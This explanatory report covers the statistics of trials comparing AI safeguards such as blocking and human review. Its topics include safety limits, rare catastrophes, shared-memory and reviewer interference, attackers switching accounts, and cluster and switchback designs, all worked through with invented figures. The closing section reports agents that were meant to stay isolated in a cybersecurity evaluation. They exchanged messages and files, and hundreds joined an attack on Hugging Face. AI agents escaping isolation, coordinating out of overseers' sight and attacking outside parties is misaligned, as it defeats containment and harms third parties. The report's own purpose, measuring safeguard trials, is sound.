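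These tests control false alarms, but the absence of an alarm is not evidence of safety. An operator more concerned about missing a harmful safeguard than about stopping unnecessarily can lower the threshold. Stopping at 5 instead of 20 ends harmful trials earlier but allows false alarms in up to 20% of trials.

### What the guarantees assume

A limit set relative to the baseline is only as accurate as the operator's estimate of the baseline. Five harms in 10,000 blocked requests are consistent with a true rate from 1.6 to 11.7 per 10,000. Wu and colleagues handle an unknown baseline by estimating it during the trial and using the less favorable end of its confidence interval. If the help desk had to assume a baseline of 1.6 per 10,000, the share of requests it could send to review would fall from one in 30 to fewer than one in 110. Estimating the baseline to within about 10% would take some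 770,000 blocked requests.

The baseline's harm rate can also change. If attacks became less common and blocking led to only 3 harms per 10,000, a cap fixed at 5.5 would allow 83% more harm than the baseline instead of 10%.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) presents a method for applying safety limits in trials where the operator sees only the new treatment's outcome and has to estimate what the standard treatment would have done. The method uses past data to put an upper or lower bound on that missing outcome, and limits how often the new treatment may do worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. When conditions drift, it gives more weight to recent data and uses the standard treatment at every other step. This keeps the comparison current but leaves fewer cases for learning about the alternatives.

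Harm also has to be measurable with equal accuracy under each safeguard. If the help desk noticed every harm after a block but only half the harms after a review, review's true rate of 8 would appear to be 4. The safety check would then treat review as safer than block and stop restricting review.

Finally, the limit is only guaranteed to hold if the statistical model and the assumed worst case are right. Amani and colleagues assume that harm is a weighted sum of an option's features and that the operator knows a bound on the weights. Suppose the help desk assumes a worst case of 20 harms per 10,000 for review, but the true rate is 50. Sending one request in 30 to review would then cause (29 × 5 + 50)/30 = 6.5 harms per 10,000, which is 30% above the baseline instead of 10%. The rule would tighten as harms accumulated, but only after the operator had broken its limit.

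Most of these guarantees can fail even when every assumption holds. An operator that runs 20 trials a year, each with δ at 5%, could expect to break a limit about once a year.

### Limits on the average and limits in each context

A limit on average harm can hide an increase in one product. Suppose the operator blocks every risky request in both products, for an average of 22.5 harms per 10,000, and allows up to 10% more, or 24.75. Switching both products to review lowers the average to 19, well within the limit, but harm at the help desk rises from 5 to 8 per 10,000, an increase of 60%. With the chat app's rate at 30 under review, the help desk's rate could rise to 19.5, almost four times its baseline, before the average reached the limit.

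A separate 10% limit for each product would cap the chat app at 44 and the help desk at 5.5. The best policy, reviewing in the chat app and blocking at the help desk, satisfies both limits.

The same kind of cancellation happens over time. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, give the example of a policy that alternates between slightly above and slightly below its budget. Its total excess stays close to zero, although it breaks the budget half the time. They instead measure

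Σₜ max(0, *V*ₜ − *b*)

where *V*ₜ is the policy's expected harm in round *t* and *b* is the budget. Safe rounds then can't offset unsafe ones.

Their algorithm gives harm no weight when estimated harm is within the budget. Otherwise, it gives harm just enough weight to return to the budget, up to a maximum. It uses only current estimates, so earlier safe behavior doesn't offset later harm. In simulations of a drone and a building's heating and cooling, its total excess over the budget was six to nine times smaller than that of two earlier methods. It still exceeded the budget while learning, so it suits limits on discomfort or cost better than limits on serious harm.

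Pandit and colleagues also prove a version of their result for limits that apply in every context, and it holds even if an adversary chooses which contexts arrive. This version needs a fallback that is safe in each context by some margin, whereas an average limit needs only a policy that is safe on average.

Per-context limits also divide the data. If 50 companies shared the help desk's traffic equally, each would send 200 risky requests a month. A separate trial for each company would take 94 years, even with an equal split. It is more practical to set separate limits for a few groups, chosen in advance by how vulnerable they are or how differently a safeguard might affect them, and one overall limit for everyone else.

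### Catastrophic events

Like regret, a limit on expected harm treats harms as interchangeable, so it offers no real protection against a single catastrophe. Suppose each reviewed request has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing an incident that harms 1,000 people. The expected harm is one person per 10,000 requests, the same as from a common but minor fault that harms one person in every 10,000 requests.

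The trial would also be very unlikely to reveal the danger, because the incident has only a 0.7% chance of happening in 71,000 reviewed requests. If it did happen, the help desk would have to block 20 million requests to restore the budget, at a rate of 0.5 per 10,000 blocked requests.

Limiting the harm that actually occurs is also insufficient. A 99.99% chance of staying below the harm threshold on each request still allows about 12 violations in a year of 120,000 requests, and the limit does not control how large they are. Dragazis and Pacchiano's method also assumes that outcomes become rarer very quickly as they get more extreme, which is doubtful for catastrophes.

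An operator should keep actions that could be catastrophic out of the randomisation, as the HeartSteps trial did with suggestions to people who were driving.

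## What if the compared groups share data, memory or reviewers?

The sample sizes and safety limits so far assume no interference, meaning that the safeguard given to one case never changes the outcome of another. Interference can occur even between users who never meet. The same moderators may read their requests, the same filter may learn from them, or an agent may store a lesson from one user and apply it to the next.

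### Split trials and full rollouts

With interference, a request has more than two potential outcomes. Its outcome depends on *z*, the full list of which request received which safeguard, so we can write it as *Y*ᵢ(*z*). An operator choosing between block and review wants to know the full-rollout effect:

full-rollout effect = average of *Y*ᵢ(review for everyone) − *Y*ᵢ(block for everyone)

A live trial instead measures the split-trial effect, the difference in harm between reviewed and blocked requests while the system is using both. This equals the full-rollout effect if there is no interference. If there is interference, random assignment still makes the groups alike, but the system handles neither group under the conditions of a full rollout.

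Suppose the chat app's moderators let through 30 harms per 10,000 requests when half of the risky requests go to review. If all of them went to review, the moderators would have to rush, and the rate would rise to 38. In the trial, review would prevent 10 more harms per 10,000 requests than blocking, but in a full rollout it would prevent only 2 more.

The operator can avoid this error by giving each moderator the same workload during the test as after a full rollout. If the app has 20 moderators and 10,000 risky requests a month, each moderator would handle 500 after a full rollout. An even split sends only 5,000 requests to review, so ten moderators should work on them.

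### Versions that learn from each other's records

Sharing records can bias the comparison when the safeguards are retrained during the trial. Suppose the operator compares two filters and retrains both every week on moderators' verdicts. Filter A sends borderline requests to moderators, while filter B handles them automatically. If the operator pools the records, B is also trained on the verdicts for A's borderline requests, so it looks better in the trial than it would if deployed without A.

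Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error symbiosis bias. Without a term for the number of items a recommender can choose from, their model is

*Y*ᵢ = β(*z*ᵢ) + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ γ(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)

where *z*ᵢ is the version that serves user *i*, β is how well that version does without new records, and *w*ᵢⱼ is how much user *j*'s records influence what user *i* receives. The last term, γ(*a*, *b*), is the value to version *a* of records collected under version *b*.

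Suppose the two filters start out equally good. Training either filter on records from all traffic would prevent 8 harms per 10,000 requests if filter A had collected the records, and 2 if filter B had.

| Harms prevented by learning, per 10,000 (invented) | Filter A | Filter B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollout of each filter | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Even split, pooled records | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 |
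| Even split, separate records | 4 | 1 | 3 |

When the filters learn from pooled records, the comparison shows no advantage for A. With separate records, it shows only half of A's true advantage, because each filter learns from half as much data.

Separate records can also make equally good filters appear different. Suppose training either filter on records from all the traffic would prevent 8 harms per 10,000. If the operator gives one filter 90% of the traffic and the other 10%, training would prevent 7.2 harms per 10,000 with the first and 0.8 with the second. To correct for this, Brennan and colleagues describe comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. With two groups of 10%, training would prevent 0.8 with either filter. That comparison is fair, but it tests the filters with far less data than either would have after a full rollout. In practice,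 extra data usually helps less and less, so the losses from having less data are probably smaller than the simple model suggests.

Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items and tested four recommendation algorithms in pairs. Pooling the data biased most of the comparisons, and in the worst cases it exaggerated almost tenfold how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations. Separating the data reduced the bias by an amount that depended on the pair of algorithms. Randomising clusters of similar users, the main alternative, also reduced it.

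The same team found signs of the problem in a live test that showed more recently published content to users in some countries. Users in the other countries also watched more recent content, and the increase was larger in countries whose tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries. Leakage through shared training data would produce this pattern. However, the evidence is a correlation across countries, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rigorously establish the cause.

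### When a trial picks the wrong winner

An operator may not need the exact size of an effect if the trial identifies the better alternative. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) examines when a trial does this. In the paper's model, two users arrive at each step, and a coin flip assigns one to each of two bandit algorithms. Each algorithm chooses an option based on a shared record of both algorithms' past results, then adds its own result to that record. The trial compares the regret of the two algorithms, and the better algorithm is the one that would have the lower regret if it served everyone.

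Whether the trial gets this right depends on why the worse algorithm is worse:

- If it explores too much, the trial ranks the algorithms correctly. It keeps paying for unnecessary exploration whether or not it shares data.
- If it explores too little, the trial ranks them the wrong way round. It uses what the other algorithm learns without paying for the exploration.

Li and colleagues prove this for several standard algorithms. A greedy algorithm running alone can settle permanently on a worse option, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users, *T*. When it shares records with a method that explores enough, the greedy algorithm's regret stays below a constant. The exploring method's regret still grows at least as fast as ln *T*, so the greedy algorithm appears to be better.

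The chat app operator who abandoned review too early shows how serious this mistake could be. In about 75% of cases, that operator settled permanently on blocking requests, causing 10 extra harms per 10,000, or 7.5 on average across all cases. Suppose a rival algorithm always keeps 10% of traffic on each safeguard and sends the rest to the better one, which causes 1 extra harm per 10,000 in the long run. If the two shared records, the first operator's rule would get enough evidence from the rival to return to review, and its extra harm would fall to almost zero. The trial would then show the rule causing about 1 fewer harm per 10,000 than the rival. If the rule were adopted everywhere, it would no longer have the rival's records and would cause 6.5 more harms per 10,000 than the rival would.

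Li and colleagues propose a warning sign for operators who increase traffic in stages. If sending more traffic to the apparent winner makes the overall average worse, that algorithm may depend on the other algorithm's exploration. In the example, overall harm would rise once too few requests went to the other algorithm.

This check is easy to run when outcomes are common, but the proofs assume that each stage starts fresh. In a real rollout, the earlier records stay in the pool and may keep the greedy algorithm working well for some time. A rise in attacks during a later stage could also trigger a false warning. The evidence so far consists of proofs and simulations.

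None of this affects a trial that compares two fixed rules, such as block and review, with every other component frozen. But if the operator will let a filter keep learning after the trial, a comparison with the filter frozen doesn't show how well it will learn.

### Sharing only some records

An operator can also share with each version only the records it might have produced itself. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, tested this in online advertising, where a model chooses an ad for each page view and bids for the space. They replayed the old model's records through the new model and added a record to the new model's training data only if the new model would have ranked the same ad highly enough and bid a similar amount or more.

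The aim was to match a reference model that had learned only from its own records while serving all traffic. In the simulation, Oh and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each model's choices differed from the reference model's. In the live test, they compared cost per click, which was 19.58 for the reference model.

| Records kept from the other model | Simulation: KL divergence × 1,000 | Live test: cost per click |
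|---|---|---|
| All | 6.61 | 9.73 |
| None | 0.80 | 10.74 |
| Only those with the same choice of ad | 0.51 | Not tested |
| Only those where the new model would bid at least as much | 6.82 | 20.02 |
| Moderate limits on both differences | 2.87 | 24.94 |

In the simulation, the best filter kept about 22% of the other model's records and beat complete separation in all ten runs. But in the live test, the filter that had done worst in the simulation came closest to the reference cost. The live test covered one advertiser for three days, and the 95% interval for the reference model's cost ran from 13.33 to 32.16, so the ranking of the filters could easily be due to chance.

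The method is promising, but the right filter depends on the setting. Finding it also requires a reference model, and Oh and colleagues created theirs by giving the new model all traffic for two days. An operator with an untested safeguard could rarely do this within its safety limits. When comparing two harm filters, a cautious starting point would be to share a record only when both would have handled the request the same way.

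### Reviewers who have seen earlier cases

People learn from earlier cases too. Suppose the operator tests a tool that advises moderators whether to block a request, and shows its recommendation for a random half of requests. A moderator who sees many recommendations may come to rely on them or start ignoring them. Either way, how the moderator handles one request depends on which earlier requests came with a recommendation.

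Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model this for judges who see computer-generated risk scores. A judge has a default decision for each case, and follows a conflicting recommendation with probability *J*. They consider three ways that *J* could change:

- **Exposure:** *J* rises with the share of earlier cases that came with a recommendation, because people prefer to work in a consistent way.
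- **Capacity:** *J* falls with the share of earlier cases that came with a high-risk warning, because a person can respond to only so many.
- **Trust:** *J* falls with the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw the system make a mistake.

In an invented example, following every recommendation would make moderators block 10 percentage points more requests. Under the exposure model, let *J* = 0.5 + 0.4*e*, where *e* is the share of earlier cases with a recommendation. If the operator randomises cases, *e* is about 0.5, so *J* is about 0.7 and the tool appears to raise blocking by about 7 points. After a full rollout, every case would come with a recommendation, so *J* would be 0.9 and the tool would raise blocking by 9 points.

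Under the capacity model, suppose that *J* = 0.5 − 0.4*h*, where *h* is the share of earlier cases with a high-risk warning, and that half of all recommendations are high-risk. Randomising cases gives *h* = 0.25 and an effect of 4 points, but a full rollout would give *h* = 0.5 and an effect of 3 points. The trial can therefore make the tool look better or worse than it is, and the operator may not know which to expect.

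As a remedy, Raji and Liu examine randomising reviewers, so that each one sees recommendations on all cases or on none. Each reviewer then works under the conditions of one of the two policies.

This requires more reviewers than many operators have. Suppose the tool would lower the chat app's harm rate under review from 30 to 20 per 10,000. A trial that randomised independent cases would need about 39,000 requests per arm to detect the drop. If the operator instead randomised moderators, with ten in each arm and a standard deviation of 5 per 10,000 between their harm rates, it would need about 64,000 requests per arm. With a standard deviation of 8, no number of requests would be enough, because more requests would not reduce the chance differences between the two groups of moderators. The operator would have to recruit more moderators or adjust for their earlier records.

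The evidence that reviewers behave this way in trials is still weak. Raji and Liu used data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. The trial's team found no significant spillover between cases. Raji and Liu argue that the team's test could not have detected this kind of spillover because it examined the order of cases, and the judge's average exposure to the scores stayed close to half in any order.

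The researchers then combined the real case records with simulated judges. Changing how the simulation assigned scores to judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but barely changed it for white men. These results show how large the error could be if judges behaved as the models assume, but they don't establish that real judges behave that way.

### Lessons that reach untreated users

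A safeguard can also change the system that serves everyone. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case from one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. It randomly chose 10% of its users and ranked these videos higher in their feeds between 1 and 5 a.m.

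The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app during those hours and 2.18% more overall. Their engagement remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the videos revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated, so it began to suggest more related content. In line with this, its later recommendations shifted most towards topics that often appeared alongside celebrity content. They cannot fully rule out that the videos simply made people like the platform more.

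What the recommender learned could also affect the control group, which did not get the promotion. The system trains some parts of its model on all users' behavior, and videos that become popular with treated users can rise in other people's feeds. Luo and colleagues reason that this would move the control group in the same direction as the treated group and narrow the gap between them, so they describe their estimates as lower bounds.

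They did not measure this spillover but give good reasons to expect it to be small. Only a tenth of users received the promotion, and it changed about 0.25% of the videos recommended to them each day. The platform also updates its models in batches, and each person's recommendations depend mainly on their own viewing history.

Even a moderate spillover would make an effect much harder to detect in a trial of rare harms. Suppose the chat app uses moderators' verdicts to improve a filter that serves both groups, and the block group gets half of review's benefit. The block group's harm rate falls from 40 to 35 per 10,000, while the review group's rate is 30, so the measured difference is 5 per 10,000 instead of 10.

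| Invented figures | No spillover | Half the benefit spills over |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per 10,000, block / review | 40 / 30 | 35 / 30 |
| Difference the trial shows | 10 | 5 |
| Requests needed per arm | 55,000 | 203,000 |
| Duration at 10,000 requests a month | 11 months | 41 months |

Halving the difference makes the required sample roughly four times as large. If the operator kept its planned 55,000 requests per arm, its chance of detecting the difference would fall from 80% to about 31%. The larger sample would restore the 80% chance, but the estimate would still be half the full-rollout effect. If the operator considered 10 prevented harms worth the cost of moderation, but not 5, it would wrongly reject review.

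Spillovers do not always make a safeguard look less effective. Some AI agents deliberately carry lessons from one user to another. ShareMem, the design in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), shares reusable experience between users and stores their personal preferences separately. Separate storage helps with privacy, but the shared experience would still affect both groups in a trial. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examine how users of agents with shared state can unintentionally contaminate each other's results. For example, a help-desk agent might learn from one company that refunds need no approval, then apply this rule at another company that requires it.

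Suppose review alone prevents 10 harms per 10,000, but the agent stores misleading lessons from reviewed conversations, which would add 3 harms per 10,000 after a full rollout. In a trial with two equal groups, the agent would store half as many of these lessons and apply them to both groups, adding about 1.5 harms per 10,000 to each. The trial would still show a difference of 10, but a full rollout would prevent only 7.

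### Checking whether the groups are separate

The most obvious test for spillover is whether the control group's harm rate changes as more users receive the new safeguard. This is rarely practical for rare harms. In the example where half of review's benefit spills over, suppose the spillover is proportional to the share of users on review. Block's harm rate would then be 39 per 10,000 with 10% of users on review and 35 with 50%. Detecting that change would take about 360,000 blocked requests at each stage. It is cheaper to check the shared components directly:

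- List everything that both groups use and that can change during the trial, such as model weights, filters, agent memory and moderation queues. Record which group can alter each one and which group it affects.
- Put a harmless marker, such as an invented product name, into a conversation from a test account in the treated group. Then search for it in the control group's memory and answers.
- Run a fixed set of requests through the control group's system every week. A lasting change in its answers suggests that it is learning from something.
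- Count how many control users encounter the treatment. In the sleep-reminder experiment, 2.26% of control users received a reminder video, compared with 18.48% of treated users.
- Compare each moderator's workload and number of recommendations with what they would be after a full rollout. Also check whether moderators handle requests without recommendations differently once the trial begins.
- If two learning versions share records, check whether the apparent winner still does well when it can no longer use the other version's new records.

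## What if users, attackers or agents cross between groups?

People can cause interference by moving between groups, even if the groups share no moderators, data or memory. An attacker whose request fails in one group may open a second account and try again under the other group's safeguard. This is displacement, in which a safeguard shifts harm elsewhere instead of preventing it.

Suppose half of the users in the chat app from the two-setting example get review and the other half get block. Without switching, block would lead to 40 harms per 10,000 requests. Review stops 10 of these, but half of the stopped attempts then succeed from accounts on block. The trial therefore shows 30 harms per 10,000 under review and 45 under block, a difference of 15. If every account got review, nobody could switch to one on block, so the rate would fall from 40 to 30, a difference of 10.

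The trial therefore overstates the benefit of review by 50%. Detecting this larger difference also takes about 26,000 requests per arm instead of 55,000, so the wrong estimate would look unusually convincing.

The size of the error depends on how the operator splits the traffic, because the displaced harms fall on the users still on block. If a share *s* of users gets review, the block group's rate is 40 + 5*s*/(1 − *s*).

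| Share of users on review (invented figures) | Harms per 10,000 under review | Under block | Difference | Across all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 40.6 | 10.6 | 39.5 |
| 50% | 30 | 45 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 30 | 85 | 55 | 35.5 |
| 100% | 30 | – | – | 30 |

The figure for 90% is probably too high, since attackers would struggle to find one of the few accounts still on block. But the pattern is a problem for adaptive allocation, because every shift of traffic towards review makes block look worse, which leads to a further shift.

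Giving review to only a tenth of users almost removes the error, but it makes the trial longer because the review group collects data slowly. The operator would need about 240,000 requests in total instead of 110,000, which would take two years instead of eleven months.

### When displacement hides a safeguard's value

An operator that traces second accounts back to their owners can make the opposite mistake. If it counts each harm against the group where the attacker started, the rate is 30 + 5 = 35 for review and 40 for block. The difference of 5 is half the gain from a full rollout. This count follows the earlier rule of including retries with the original request, but the retries succeeded only because accounts on block were available.

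Comparing the whole app before and during the trial also understates the benefit. The overall rate falls from 40 to 37.5, which is only a quarter of the full gain, even though half the users have review.

Reporting the difference both with and without tracing is useful. In the example, the true gain of 10 lies between 5 and 15, but only if the displaced attempts would fail once everyone had review. If attackers went to the help desk or a competitor's product instead, the trial would show 30 harms against 40, but 5 of the 10 harms that review seemed to prevent would have happened elsewhere. Dividing the chat app's users differently would not reveal those 5 harms, but the operator can at least measure harm at its own help desk during the trial.

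In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) found good evidence of displacement in a job placement programme for young, educated job seekers in France. After eight months, those offered help were significantly more likely to have found a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and seem to have come partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme had very little net benefit.

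Job seekers compete for a limited number of vacancies, so the size of that effect is weak evidence about attackers. There seems to be no published estimate of how often attackers switch accounts during a trial of AI safeguards. The example's figure of one half is a guess, and an operator would have to measure the real figure or plan for a range.

### Randomising whole clusters

One remedy is to put people who might use each other's accounts in the same group. In cluster randomisation, the operator sorts accounts into clusters, such as all the staff of one company or all the accounts that share a device or payment card. It then randomly assigns each cluster as a whole, so every account in it gets the same safeguard. An employee who is blocked and borrows a colleague's account will then face the same block.

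The cost is a larger sample, because people in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose each of *m* users in a cluster has an outcome with variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their total consists of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, so the variance of their average is

[*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²] / *m*² = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If the *m* users in a cluster were independent, the variance of their mean outcome would be σ²/*m*. A correlation of ρ between users in the same cluster multiplies that variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. The same multiplier applies to repeated requests from one user. With 50 users per cluster and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. If each user sends one risky request, the chat trial then needs about 109,000 requests per arm instead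 of 55,000, and lasts 22 months.

Adding users to existing clusters soon adds little information. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.02, a cluster of 50 users provides as much information as 25 independent users, and a cluster of 5,000 provides as much as 49.5. The limit for a cluster of any size is 1/ρ, or 50 independent users. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) similarly emphasises that the smallest detectable effect depends on the trial's duration and the effective number of assigned units, not just the number of rows of data.

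Cluster randomisation assumes that nobody crosses between clusters. A small amount of crossing changes the result only slightly. If only 1 of the 10 stopped attempts succeeded from a cluster on block, instead of 5, the result would be 30 against 41, close to the true gain. But devices and payment cards link ordinary users more reliably than they link attackers, who have good reason to use new devices and cards.

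### What LinkedIn gained from better clusters

*Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) reports how far improved clustering can reduce crossing between groups. LinkedIn wanted to know how changing what viewers see affects the creators whose posts they read. If it randomised viewers one by one, about half of every creator's audience would get the change, so there would be no differently exposed groups of creators to compare.

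LinkedIn instead assigns creators to two groups at random, then places each viewer in the group whose creators they interact with most. Some of a creator's audience still ends up in the opposite group. To reduce this, the algorithm removes the creators whose audiences cross over most, reassigns their viewers to the remaining creators, and repeats.

| Method | Interactions that cross groups | Creators kept |
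|---|---|---|
| Starting clusters | 30.0% | 2.21 million |
| Drop every creator with more than 20% crossing | 28.7% | 0.34 million |
| Five rounds of removing and reassigning | 17.5% | 1.83 million |

Dropping creators without reassigning their viewers removed 85% of the sample and had almost no benefit, because the viewers still interacted with creators in both groups.

With the five rounds, a trial would measure 65% of the full effect instead of 40%, assuming, as Su and Yan do, that every treated viewer adds the same amount to a creator's outcome. If a share λ of interactions crosses in each direction, creators in the treated group have 1 − λ of their audience treated and the others have λ, so the measured difference is 1 − 2λ of the full effect.

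For LinkedIn's job market, the team first grouped employers that attract the same job seekers, then applied the same process. In offline tests, crossing fell from 15.25% to 6.65%, which would raise the detectable share from about 70% to 87%. But crossing was about 16% in the live job experiment, because LinkedIn restricted which users were eligible and built the network from a different period. Su and Yan also claim a threefold reduction for the creator method, from about 28% to 9%, but the lowest figure in their detailed results is 17.5%. Both live experiments found statistically significant improvements, but Su and Yan don't give the effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much the better clusters changed the conclusions.

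They correct for the remaining crossing by dividing the measured effect by 1 − 2λ, or by a similar fraction when crossing differs between groups. This correction is unsuitable when attackers switch accounts, because the crossing at LinkedIn makes the groups more alike and shrinks the difference between them, whereas displacement enlarges it. Dividing the chat app's measured effect of 15 by 0.65 would give 23, even further from the true gain of 10.

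The method also removes the most connected creators from the sample, and LinkedIn reweights the rest to represent everyone. Reweighting works if the creators who remain respond like similar creators who were removed. That assumption is doubtful for safeguards if the most connected accounts belong to the most active attackers.

### Switching the whole system back and forth

In a switchback trial, the operator divides time into blocks instead of dividing users into groups, and flips a coin before each block to choose the safeguard that everybody gets during it. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way of setting fares. Giving the new fares to some drivers could change the behavior of the others, so the company treats the whole city as a single unit.

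Attackers then can't look for an account with a weaker safeguard, but they can wait for a day when the safeguard is weaker. Statisticians call it carry-over when a safeguard used in one period affects outcomes in later ones. Suppose the chat app flips a coin each day to choose between review and block, and half of the attempts that review stops on one day succeed the next day if that day uses block.

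| Invented figures | Harms per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Review day | 30 |
| Block day after another block day | 40 |
| Block day after a review day | 45 |

Block days average 42.5, so a simple comparison gives a difference of 12.5. If the operator uses only days that follow a day with the same safeguard, it compares 30 with 40 and gets the correct difference of 10.

Bojinov and colleagues generalise this approach. If carry-over lasts *m* periods, they use an outcome only if the safeguard was the same in that period and the *m* periods before it. They weight the outcome by the inverse of the probability of that run, as in off-policy evaluation. With daily coin flips and a carry-over of two days, a run of three review days has a probability of 1/8, so each outcome from such a run would count eight times.

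The length of the blocks involves a trade-off. Short blocks rarely produce long enough runs of one safeguard, while long blocks leave too few coin flips. Bojinov and colleagues prove that the best plan uses a fair coin and flips it at periods

1, 2*m* + 1, 3*m* + 1, …, (*n* − 2)*m* + 1

in a trial of *nm* periods, where *n* is at least 4. The blocks are as long as the carry-over, except for the first and last, which are twice as long. In a 12-day trial with a two-day carry-over, the operator would flip on days 1, 5, 7 and 9.

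"Best" here means the smallest variance in the worst case. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) points out that this isn't the same as the smallest variance under typical conditions. But the plan also did well in Bojinov and colleagues' less extreme simulations, where flipping every period gave a variance 28% to 32% larger than the plan's.

Overestimating how long carry-over lasts is safer than underestimating it. In one simulation, the true effect was 3 and carry-over lasted two periods. Assuming three periods still gave an average estimate of 3, but raised the variance from 8.0 to 11.9. Assuming one period gave an average estimate of 2, and the smaller variance made this wrong estimate look more precise.

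An operator could test the assumed length of the carry-over by running two trials with different block lengths and comparing the results. Bojinov and colleagues suggest that such a test needs a trial more than 100 times as long as the carry-over. If attackers wait up to a week, the trial would have to run for about two years.

Switchbacks are also inefficient for rare harms. With a one-day carry-over, the operator would discard about half of the chat app's days because they follow a day with the other safeguard, and the trial would take at least 22 months. A wave of attacks also hits only the safeguard running that day.

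Su and Yan reject switchbacks for LinkedIn because creators' habits persist from one period to the next and their responses take days to appear. A delay in observing harm is less of a problem by itself, since the operator can count the harm in the period when the request arrived. Switchbacks are harder to interpret when the treatment in one period changes how people behave in later periods.

Finally, a switchback exposes everyone to a new safeguard at once. A bug that led to 500 harms per 10,000 requests would cause about 17 harms in the chat app in one day, so the operator should run a canary test first.

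### Varying the share of treated users

Two-stage randomisation measures the spillover itself. The operator first randomly assigns each cluster a share of users to receive the new safeguard, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, then randomly chooses which users in the cluster receive it. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) developed the theory in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, motivated by infectious disease, where one person's vaccination can protect others.

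Suppose attackers in the chat app switch accounts only within their own cluster.

| Share of cluster on review (invented figures) | Harms per 10,000 under review | Under block | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 30 | 45 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 30 | – | 30 |

These rates give four different effects:

- **Direct effect:** the difference between review and block within the mixed clusters, 30 − 45 = −15.
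- **Indirect effect:** the change for users on block when half of their cluster gets review, 45 − 40 = +5. This is the spillover.
- **Total effect:** the difference between having review in a mixed cluster and having block in an untreated one, 30 − 40 = −10. It equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect.
- **Overall effect:** the change for the cluster as a whole, which is −2.5 at 50% and −10 at 100%.

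The direct effect is what an ordinary split trial estimates, and the overall effect at 100% is the full-rollout effect.

Crepon and colleagues used this design to detect displacement among job seekers. They randomly assigned 235 local labor markets to have 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers treated, then randomly chose individuals in each market to meet that percentage. Researchers in Honduras used a similar design in a trial of health advice, with villages in place of labor markets and households in place of job seekers. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* explains that they assumed effects could spread within villages but not between them, and that only the proportion of treated households mattered.

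The second assumption is risky when applied to attackers. Two clusters could each have half of their accounts on review and still have very different amounts of displacement if the accounts left on block in one cluster belong to people who readily share passwords.

*Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that researchers rarely run two-stage trials. One obvious obstacle is the sample size. Detecting the rise from 40 to 45 would take about 266,000 blocked requests in the untreated clusters and as many in the mixed ones, before any allowance for the design effect. The chat app would need more than six years to collect them. An operator that only wants the full-rollout effect can leave out the mixed clusters and run an ordinary cluster trial. To study displacement, it could count near-identical requests from different accounts, which are probably much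 more common than harms.

### When every cluster is connected

Attackers who trade accounts on a public forum can reach every cluster. Suppose half of all users have review and attackers move freely between clusters, so a displaced attempt is equally likely to move to any account on block.

| Design | Main assumption | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster randomisation | Effects don't cross between clusters | A difference of 15 instead of 10 |
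| Two-stage randomisation | Effects don't cross between clusters, and only the treated share matters within them | A spillover of 0 instead of 5 |
| Switchback | Carry-over ends within the assumed time | Still 10, if the assumption holds |

The two-stage result is particularly misleading. Displaced attempts also reach the untreated clusters, so Block's rate is 45 in both the mixed and the untreated clusters. Because the spillover is the same everywhere, the trial doesn't detect it.

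Research on HIV prevention among people who use drugs faces a similar difficulty. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* explains that a two-stage trial is possible if the network splits into separate components. If each person instead affects their nearest contacts, the sets of affected people overlap, and researchers may be unable to assign each set separately.

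A switchback is then the most natural choice if effects fade quickly. If they don't, the operator can give the new safeguard to a small share of users, which keeps the displaced harms thinly spread. It could also compare whole countries or products, but it would have only a few units, and they would differ in many other ways. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* finds that the best choice among user, cluster, switchback and mixed designs depends on how the interference arises.

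### Agents that are supposed to work alone

Runs of an AI agent can be far from independent, even when developers start thousands of them in separate environments. Tests usually count each run as an independent case, and developers may assume that nothing passes between them.

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, intending to keep them fully isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within six days. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's data cover all but a small part of the communication.

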